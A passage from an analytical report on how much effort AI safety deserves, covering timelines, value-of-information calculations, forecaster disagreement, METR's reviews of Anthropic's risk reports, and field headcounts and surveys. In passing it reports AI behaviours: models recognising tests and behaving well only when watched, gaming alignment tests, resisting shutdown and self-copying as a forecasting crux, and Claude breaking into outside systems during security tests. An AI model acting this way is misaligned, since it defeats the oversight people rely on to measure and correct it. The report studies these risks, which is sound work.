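That model assumes that present work has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that work attracts more work, so raising the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, this benefit is the same whenever AI arrives. The value of extra work therefore depends on how much people have already done, because adding 1% to a smaller total takes less effort. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the early case is about two-thirds as valuable.

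Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded that the cases were of similar value, though he tentatively favoured more work on the early case. The inputs are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. The first model gives 0.12 if every input takes its lowest estimate and 153 if every input takes its highest. The second model's range is 0.17 to 17. The estimators were also colleagues at one institute, so their agreement on any point is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people.

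The early case in Cotton-Barratt's comparison, in which AGI arrives by 2035, no longer looks unlikely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The median of 0.22 now looks too low, although it may have been reasonable in 2015. If the estimators had considered the early and late cases equally likely, the two models would have given 15 and 3, both favouring the early case. Cotton-Barratt had warned that people might avoid work on the early case because it would probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

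### The argument in 2026

The same dispute arises over much earlier dates. *Leverage* is how much a unit of work achieves if a given scenario turns out to be the real one. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt the common claim that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon. That claim is based on the idea that fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk will be greater. But if AI takes longer, the field has more time to grow and to learn what matters. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good.

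Two of the group's researchers, Mia and Will, separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if humanity avoids a takeover. They did this for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities, such as the chance that a handful of people don't seize nearly all power. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) An early date leaves institutions less time to prevent such a seizure, and a late one makes authoritarian countries more likely to control more of the future. On these estimates, the future is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. If the two dates are equally likely, a person who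 could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 should work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars within two years, so donors should aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should consider dates around 2045. A group can follow all this advice by having each person aim for the date that suits them, instead of dividing their time among several.

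The numbers deserve little weight because Will's are about a fifth to a third of Mia's, and both researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 case first. A more reliable conclusion is that comparing dates requires an estimate of how valuable success would be, which Cotton-Barratt's models left out.

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) against planning around any single date. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, gives an 80% range of 2027 to after 2050 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

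Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may focus too much on early arrival and undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He gives a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

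Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in the comments that most people should still concentrate on an early arrival. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. On those odds, the book keeps only half its expected value, so it would have to be twice as good as a project that pays off immediately, compared with 1.25 times as good on Ord's odds. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt and Ord are forecasting slightly different events.

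Greenblatt also thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives soon, partly because researchers can more easily plan for a world that has changed less. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, more than late-aimed work would if AI comes early. Suppose early-aimed work keeps 60% of its value if AI arrives late, and late-aimed work keeps 20% if AI arrives early. Then a person should aim at the late case only if it is more than 67% likely. If both kinds of work transferred equally well, the threshold would be 50%.

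Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) gives a reason to think long projects transfer better than this. Even a very incomplete research programme could help if AI systems later take it up, because people would then rely less on the systems' own judgement about what to study. Another reader doubted Greenblatt's view that work aimed at an early arrival of AI does little harm if AI comes late. The reader wrote that AI companies use the possibility of an early arrival to justify building more powerful systems themselves, which could make the danger arrive sooner.

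## The value of finding out how large the risk is

Ord and Greenblatt would allocate researchers differently because they disagree about a date. Others disagree about how large the danger is. A funder can pay for research on either question before committing to a large programme. The *value of information* is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something first.

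Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious. A programme against it costs 2 units, and saves 5 if the danger is serious and nothing if it isn't. If a funder pays for the programme without knowing whether the danger is serious, the expected saving is 0.5 and the average loss is 1.5, so it is better to do nothing.

Now suppose a study could show beforehand whether the danger is serious. In the 10% of cases where it is, the funder spends 2 and saves 5, for a net gain of 3. In the other 90%, the funder spends nothing. The average gain is 0.3. This is the *value of perfect information*, the most that anyone should pay for such a study.

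Real studies make mistakes, so they provide *imperfect information*. Suppose the study detects a serious danger 80% of the time, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the danger isn't serious. It then raises a correct alarm in 8% of all cases and a false one in 9%. Each correct alarm is worth 3 and each false one loses 2, so the study's value is 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06.

More than half of the alarms are false, but acting on an alarm is still worthwhile because it raises the chance that the danger is serious from 10% to 47%, and the programme breaks even at 40%. If the study raised an alarm in 15% of the cases where the danger is not serious, an alarm would raise the chance to only 37%. The study would then be worthless, because the funder would do nothing whatever it found.

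If the programme consists of 2,000 researchers working for a decade, the perfect study is worth as much as 300 of those researchers and the imperfect one as much as 60. A risk too unlikely to justify such a programme can therefore justify a small research team, if the team's findings are reliable and would change what the funder does. The figure of 60 is within the 10 to 100 people Hanson would have keep watch, but it is based on invented inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that the danger is large, also favour policies that reduce uncertainty.

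### When a study can't change the decision

The same two studies have very different values if the funder starts with a different estimate of the danger.

| Chance that the danger is serious | Value of the perfect study | Value of the imperfect study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0 |

The study is worth most when the funder puts the chance of danger at 40%, because the funder is then undecided about paying for the programme. At 90%, the funder would pay even after a reassuring result, which would lower the estimate only to 67%. At 1%, an alarm would raise the estimate only to 7.5%, which is far too low to act on. An alarm has to be more reliable when the danger is less likely, so at 1% the study would be worth something only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.2%.

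Checking each alarm helps a good deal. Suppose a second team with the same error rates repeats the study whenever the first team raises an alarm, and the funder acts only if both teams raise one. At 10%, the value rises from 0.06 to 0.17, and the second team has to work in only 17% of cases. The 0.17 figure assumes the two teams make their mistakes independently.

If the programme would save 50 units instead of 5, it breaks even when the danger has a 4% chance of being serious. A funder who puts that chance at 10% should therefore pay for the programme even without a study, and a study is useful only because it might show that the programme is unnecessary. The imperfect study is worth 0.66. If it detected only 60% of serious dangers, it would be worth nothing, because a reassuring result would leave a 4.7% chance, still above the break-even point, and the funder would carry on. Missed dangers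 do the most harm when the funder would otherwise act, as in this case, while false alarms do the most harm when the funder would otherwise do nothing.

### Putting a price on research about catastrophes

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) proposes a way to estimate the value of information about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) without putting a price on human lives. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so a calculation that relied on one could give almost any answer. Barrett instead asks how much a funder could spend on research before the research made reducing the risk more expensive overall.

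Suppose that without research the funder would pay $100 million for a measure that lowers the risk by one in a million. Research then reveals another measure, at the same price, that lowers it by 1.5 in a million. The funder could have paid up to $50 million for that research without getting less risk reduction per dollar. In general, the research is worth

*c*₁ × (*r*₂ / *r*₁) − *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *r*₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the measure the funder would have chosen without research, and *c*₂ and *r*₂ are those of the measure chosen afterwards. Barrett averages this over 10,000 simulations, with uncertain inputs drawn from ranges.

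In his example, tracking asteroids and deflecting the dangerous ones costs $7.5 billion over 30 years and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids. Storing a year's food for seven billion people costs $1,800 billion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from asteroids, from dark comets that telescopes can easily miss, and from nuclear war.

| Dangers considered | Better measure on average | Chance that the other measure is better | Value of perfect information |
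|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Tracking and deflection | 0.1% | $400 million |
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | Food stockpile | 20% | $2 billion |

Adding nuclear war to the analysis changes both which measure is best and how valuable it is to know more. Barrett concludes that funders should study several catastrophes together, starting with a rough model of all of them and adding detail where information is most valuable.

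He describes the example as highly idealised. The $400 million appears to come from the roughly ten simulations in which the food stockpile is the better measure, so another run could give a quite different number. Ranking measures by risk reduction per dollar also ignores how much risk each one removes in total. With nuclear war included, the stockpile removes more than 600 times as much risk as tracking does, and a funder who could afford it might want it regardless of what the research found.

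The example leaves out AI, which would be harder to include. Astronomers can use craters to estimate how often large objects hit the Earth, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Researchers have therefore asked forecasters what evidence would change their minds.

### Which events would change people's minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, made up of experts on the subject, gave a typical estimate of 20% for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events), gave a typical estimate of 0.12%. In April and May 2023, the participants read one another's arguments and debated them in moderated discussions. The experts spent a median of 31 hours on this and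 the superforecasters 80.

Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One was whether an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

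To rank the cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute measured how far each participant expected to change their mind. Suppose a forecaster puts the danger at 10%, and would raise this to 30% if an event happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance, the two possible estimates average 10%, as they should, but the forecaster can still expect their estimate to move a long way. A question that would leave the estimate at 10% either way has no value, as in a worked example included with the study's code, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*.

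This measures changes in belief, which may not change a decision. The funder whose programme breaks even at 40% wouldn't pay for it at 30% or at 5%, so the event in this example would be worth nothing to them. The one-point narrowing between the two groups may not change a decision either. If a programme breaks even at 4%, the concerned group would fund it and the sceptics wouldn't, both before and after the narrowing.

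The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or severe declines in population or well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come. Research on the speed of AI progress might do more to bring them closer than further arguments about whether AI can be dangerous at all.

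Better forecasting questions may also help. In another of the institute's studies, structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Those with an answer in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction by 2100 as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But that figure is based on only eight forecasters, who were again predicting how much the answers would change their own minds.

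According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters in the tournament had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less. It is a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of extinction, since a person can underestimate how capable AI will become and still be right that people will control it.

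### A test that might miss the danger

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models as of July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

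In terms of the example, the study raised no alarm, but nobody knows its detection rate. If a study detects 80% of serious dangers, a reassuring result lowers the estimated chance of serious danger from 10% to 2.4%. If it detects only 20%, the same result lowers the chance only to 9%, so the funder learns almost nothing. The same problem had come up in March, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with the company mainly about the "sensitivity" of its alignment assessment, which is another term for the detection rate.

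Detection could also be worst for the most dangerous models. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model with both traits could behave well whenever it was being tested. Researchers who measured their detection rate on less capable models would then overestimate the rate for such a model.

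Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a missed detection. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for cases where Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

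Finding all four known cases is a useful but weak check. A search with an independent 70% chance of detecting each incident would find all four 24% of the time.

METR's October review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Jurkovic and colleagues called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. The finding applies only to the models of July 2026, so somebody has to repeat the assessment for each new generation.

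The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the methods for measuring risk need work. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. She sees no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

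The example gives a rough idea of what better detection methods could be worth. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% adds 0.03 units, or 30 researchers, if the programme would save 5 units, and 0.48 units, or 480 researchers, if it would save 50. A funder who thinks the stakes are very high should therefore fund a substantial group to work on detection, even if present tests find nothing.

### Why research may be worth less than this

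A correct finding about a risk can come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, which left less time to respond if the models had crossed the threshold.

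Delay reduces the value of an imperfect study more than one might expect. In the earlier example of a programme that would save 5 units, if there is a 25% chance that a serious danger strikes before the study is finished, correct alarms save a quarter less, while false alarms waste as much as before. The value of the study then falls from 0.06 to zero. A perfect study would still be worth about 0.23.

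The people in charge may also ignore the findings. If the funder acts on only half of the alarms, for reasons unrelated to whether they are true, either study loses half its value. The two groups of forecasters barely changed their forecasts after weeks of discussion, which is a reason to expect some findings to be ignored. Companies do sometimes respond to evidence. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But a real incident is harder to dismiss than an estimate, so researchers can't count on the same response to a study.

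Some findings are largely opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

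CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single probability may be the wrong way to express it. It illustrates this with a six-sided die. If we know that one side has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. The mathematical terms for these two figures are *belief* and *plausibility*.

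Reporting both the likely range of the risk and the 
probability at which a programme breaks even would help a funder decide whether to pay for more research into the size of the risk. If the evidence puts the chance of a serious danger between 2% and 20%, a programme that breaks even at 40% isn't worthwhile anywhere in that range, so narrowing the range wouldn't change the decision. If the range is 2% to 60%, more research could change the decision.

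Research can also create hazards. All four break-ins that Anthropic reported happened during tests of what its models could do. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Publishing results about one company's risk might also increase the risk from another. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In the example, a 2% chance that the study does 3 units of damage would cancel the study's entire value of 0.06.

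## Headcounts and surveys: how many people work on AI safety and how many think it should be more

The value of one more researcher depends on how many are already working on the problem. In the 2000s, a handful of people worked on AI safety, mostly at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. One researcher recalls that in 2015 at most 30 people were doing research on existential risks from AI.

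Later counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and another 100 on governance, strategy and advocacy. Writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton reached the same total of 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) by combining three estimates, shown here with their 90% ranges.

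| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's method, which includes academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's list of organisations, slightly changed | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

The geometric means are about 310 and 110. Hilton's 90% range for the total was 200 to 1,000. He left out people still training for the field and people whose work on other AI harms might reduce existential risk indirectly. He also left out complementary roles such as support staff, which he thought might add 800 people, though his range was 2 to 2,357.

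Hilton spent about two days on the headcount and doubted that refining it would change anyone's decision, since fields of 300 and 400 people are both very small. That seems right for someone asking whether the field is neglected, but less clearly so for someone comparing AI with another risk. If returns are logarithmic and past effort is as uncertain as the headcount, one more researcher could be worth five times as much at the bottom of Hilton's range as at the top.

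### The count for 2025

In September 2025, McAleese estimated that 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical roles. He found organisations with an AI research tool, then guessed the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn pages and its published research. The list had 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but some of it comes from better searching. In his first count, McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in his second he estimated more than 100 for the same year. In the second count, he also used each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the field's size in earlier years, so the 21% annual growth rate he fitted for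 the technical field is probably too low.

People who knew particular organisations said the list undercounted some and overcounted others. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, counted about 18 technical FTEs there instead of 10. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on matters relevant to transformative AI. The list included one organisation twice and omitted several Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside self-described AI safety organisations. One reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years' counts upward, and calculated that the true technical total might be 50% to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200.

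Safety staff at the AI companies are even harder to count. McAleese listed 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. Parmy Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 at these four companies, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. Her count included roughly 200 at OpenAI, where McAleese listed 25. Six months of hiring can't explain most of that difference. McAleese counted teams working full-time on safety research or governance, but it isn't clear which jobs Olson included. Testing products for harmful answers, for example, might count as safety work under one definition but not the other. Replacing his figure for these companies with hers would raise the 2025 total to nearly 1,400.

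There seems to be no complete count for 2026. METR had 35 staff in August, compared with 31 in McAleese's 2025 list. The same list has 75 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so these government bodies make up about an eighth of its total. A reasonable guess for the whole field in 2026 is between 1,000 and 3,000 people, depending mostly on how many company employees and academics are included.

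### How many people make AI more capable

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared 300 alignment researchers in 2023 with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of more than 300 to 1. The 100,000 is a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended a single conference in 2021. It also includes people who use machine learning to read medical scans or predict crop yields, whose work does little to bring dangerous AI closer. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* similarly criticizes existing statistics, which often group many kinds of AI-related jobs together.

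The ratio of other workers to safety workers is much smaller inside the companies building the most advanced systems. Olson's 373 people were about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, or one in 30. Many of the other 10,600 sell products or run offices, so the ratio among researchers alone could be even smaller.

Computing power gives another measure. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't measure total effort. The estimate also covers only one week, and a single large training run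 could change the share a good deal.

Headcounts are becoming a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way to track how much of this research AI performs. IT之家 reports that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. If agents speed up capabilities research more than safety research, safety research could fall further behind even if the ratio of people working on each stays the same.

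Headcounts for other dangers don't provide a clear standard for how many people should work on AI safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 2,500 staff, though many of them work on matters such as medicine and farming. The United Nations unit that supports the treaty against biological weapons had three posts until 2022, when governments agreed to add a fourth. Far more people than that work on preventing pandemics, but the comparison shows that a headcount is a poor guide to how many people should work on a danger. The numbers are much larger for a danger that most people consider likely. Britain's statistics office estimated that green jobs employed the equivalent of 690,900 full-time workers in 2023.

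### How fast the field can take people in

Money doesn't seem to be the main limit on growth. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in an August 2026 interview that METR could raise the money it needed and would like to be many times larger, but couldn't find the people. According to the interview, as relayed by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR's top advertised salary is $503,000.

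AI safety has many young applicants. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field. If the field grows by 40% a year, it will add only about 440 jobs, plus any vacated by people who leave.

MATS Research, which runs one of the largest of these fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out why organisations don't hire more fellows. The main reason was a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, and some interviewees said a three-month fellowship was too short to show who could work independently. MATS may have a stake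 in these findings because it seeks donations to train researchers. Its report also gives impressions from the interviews rather than counts.

The number of juniors each senior researcher can supervise could limit how fast the field grows. Suppose each senior can supervise three juniors, juniors take five years to become senior, and nobody leaves. A field with 200 seniors and 600 juniors would have 800 seniors after five years, who could supervise 2,400 new juniors. The field would have quadrupled, growing 32% a year. If each senior could supervise only one junior, the field would double in five years, growing 15% a year.

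Starting from 1,100 people, the field would reach 3,000 in less than four years at the faster growth rate and in about seven at the slower one. Even at the faster rate, it would take 19 years to reach the 200,000 researchers that Jones's $100 billion a year could pay for. Hiring experienced people from other parts of machine learning would speed up growth, and a funder who wants the field to grow quickly should probably put more effort into that than into another student fellowship.

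AI may worsen the shortage before easing it. The people MATS Research interviewed found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions.

The funders are short of staff too. By one 2026 estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The foundation Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money. If 1,100 people, including those paid by companies and governments, each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $550 million.

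### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, most of whom don't work on safety. In its main question about outcomes, respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence" for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

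| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more or much more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 35% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, 12% wanted much more, 41% thought the existing level was about right, and 11% wanted less. AI Impacts also showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system could do great harm by pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly. About 70% agreed that this was an important problem, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Many of them therefore held a view close to Robin Hanson's, that the danger was real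 but work on it could wait.

The 2023 wave also asked about extinction directly. Each participant received one of three questions, whose exact wording appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024):

- What is the probability that future advances in AI will wipe out humanity, or leave it powerless in a way that is about as lasting and severe?
- What is the probability of human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing this?
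- What is the probability of future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years?

The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second was twice the first, though it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that describing how a disaster might happen makes it seem more probable.

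A funder also has to choose between the median and the mean. For the first question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. A funder who divides researchers among risks in proportion to probability would assign about three times as many to AI, relative to any other risk, by using the mean instead of the median. The mean makes sense if each respondent is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if some people give extreme answers carelessly.

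### How much weight these answers can bear

People who answer a survey about the future of AI may care more about the subject than those who ignore it. In the 2023 survey, 15% of those invited responded, and 70% of respondents wanted more priority for safety. The true share among everyone invited would be about 10.5% if every non-respondent disagreed and 95.5% if every non-respondent agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone can't rule out a true share of 50%.

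A more strongly self-selected group gives an idea of how large such effects can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the first extinction question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. The study attributes the gap between this audience and the AI researchers partly to self-selection, and also to slightly different wording and more than two years of rapid AI progress.

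Definitions also affect answers to the question about priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found that 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. This isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' figure of 47% in 2016, because the 2021 survey defined safety broadly enough to include making systems "more robust, more trustworthy". An engineer who wants software to crash less often could agree with that. AI Impacts kept the same definition between its surveys, counting research aimed mainly at reducing risk and not at improving capabilities, so its rise from 47% to 70% is better evidence that opinions changed.

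*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to read them. The survey's introduction compares scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science, which favours the first explanation, but the correlation is compatible with both. A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It concerns which risks to put first, not how many people should work on them.

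None of the surveys asked how many people should work on AI safety. A respondent who wants 1,200 people in a field of 1,100 and one who wants 100,000 would both answer "more", and few respondents are likely to know how many people the field has. The answers are fairly strong evidence against the idea that most AI researchers consider safety work a waste of effort, since even in 2016 only 11% wanted less of it.

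### Proposals for the right amount

The people who have proposed a number mostly reason by comparison. In a comment on Hilton's estimate, McAleese suggested that a few thousand FTEs would be "minimally sufficient", judging by what it took to solve similar problems in the past. Elsewhere he noted that such comparisons range widely, from the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, to the law of gravitation, which Newton found alone. He settled on challenges that were technical, focused and fairly recent. But a list of solved problems leaves out those that a few thousand people failed to solve, so it tends to make a few thousand look like enough.

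Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within twenty years at about 5%, which counts as a low probability in this report. He argued that the problem was solvable, that researchers could now run experiments on it, and that the effort so far had been too small for its failure to mean much. Cotton-Barratt's model supports the last point, since a little work without success rules out only the easiest versions of a problem. The comparison with vaccines is weaker, because vaccine developers knew how to test whether a vaccine worked, while nobody has an equally good test for whether a system more capable than its supervisors is safe.

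Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities, and noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. A third of the 11,000 people at the four companies would be about 3,700, ten times Olson's count. Outsiders can check whether a company meets a fixed share, and safety work grows as the company spends more on capabilities. But the choice of a third is a judgement about balance, and the case for it depends on whether the extra people could do useful work. If a company had too few supervisors, the easiest way to reach a third would be to relabel existing jobs as safety work.

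In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting capabilities research instead of adding safety researchers. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while 51% serves customers. The remaining 29% would be available for everything else, including safety, though they don't require companies to use it for safety. They aim to slow AI development in a way that outsiders can verify, and they think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Slower development would give safety researchers more time, which might help more than additional colleagues if the work has to happen in sequence.

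## How well the early predictions held up

Adding people and time helps only if the dangers researchers prepare for turn out to be real. Some early writers on AI risk described dangerous systems years before anyone could build them, so people can now compare those descriptions with existing systems.

Vague warnings, such as that a machine might resist being switched off, deserve little credit. That idea was already familiar from the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills crew members after learning that they may disconnect it. A prediction deserves more credit if informed people disagreed with it at the time and events could have proved it wrong.

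In the summer of 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, ran a quick test by asking Anthropic's Claude how accurate four documents from before 2015 looked and which of their claims were most clearly wrong. The documents were a chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and two others. Summarising the results, Muehlhauser described both Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book as mostly right about the shape of the problem but mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. He wrote that some of the behaviours Omohundro predicted had appeared, though in systems unlike those Omohundro expected. Claude rated Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

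This is weak evidence. Muehlhauser chose well-known documents from his own community, and a document is more likely to stay well known if it seems to have come true. If 40 early documents each had a one-in-four chance of looking right by luck, about ten would, and a person who remembered only those ten would see no failures. Claude also had information about events since 2015, which makes it easy to read later events into loose wording. Amodei now runs the company that makes Claude, and Muehlhauser didn't check Claude's assessments.

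Checking individual claims gives a better idea of what people got right. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is also worth checking, because Evan Hubinger and four colleagues wrote it after neural networks had become the leading approach to AI.

### What AI would be made of

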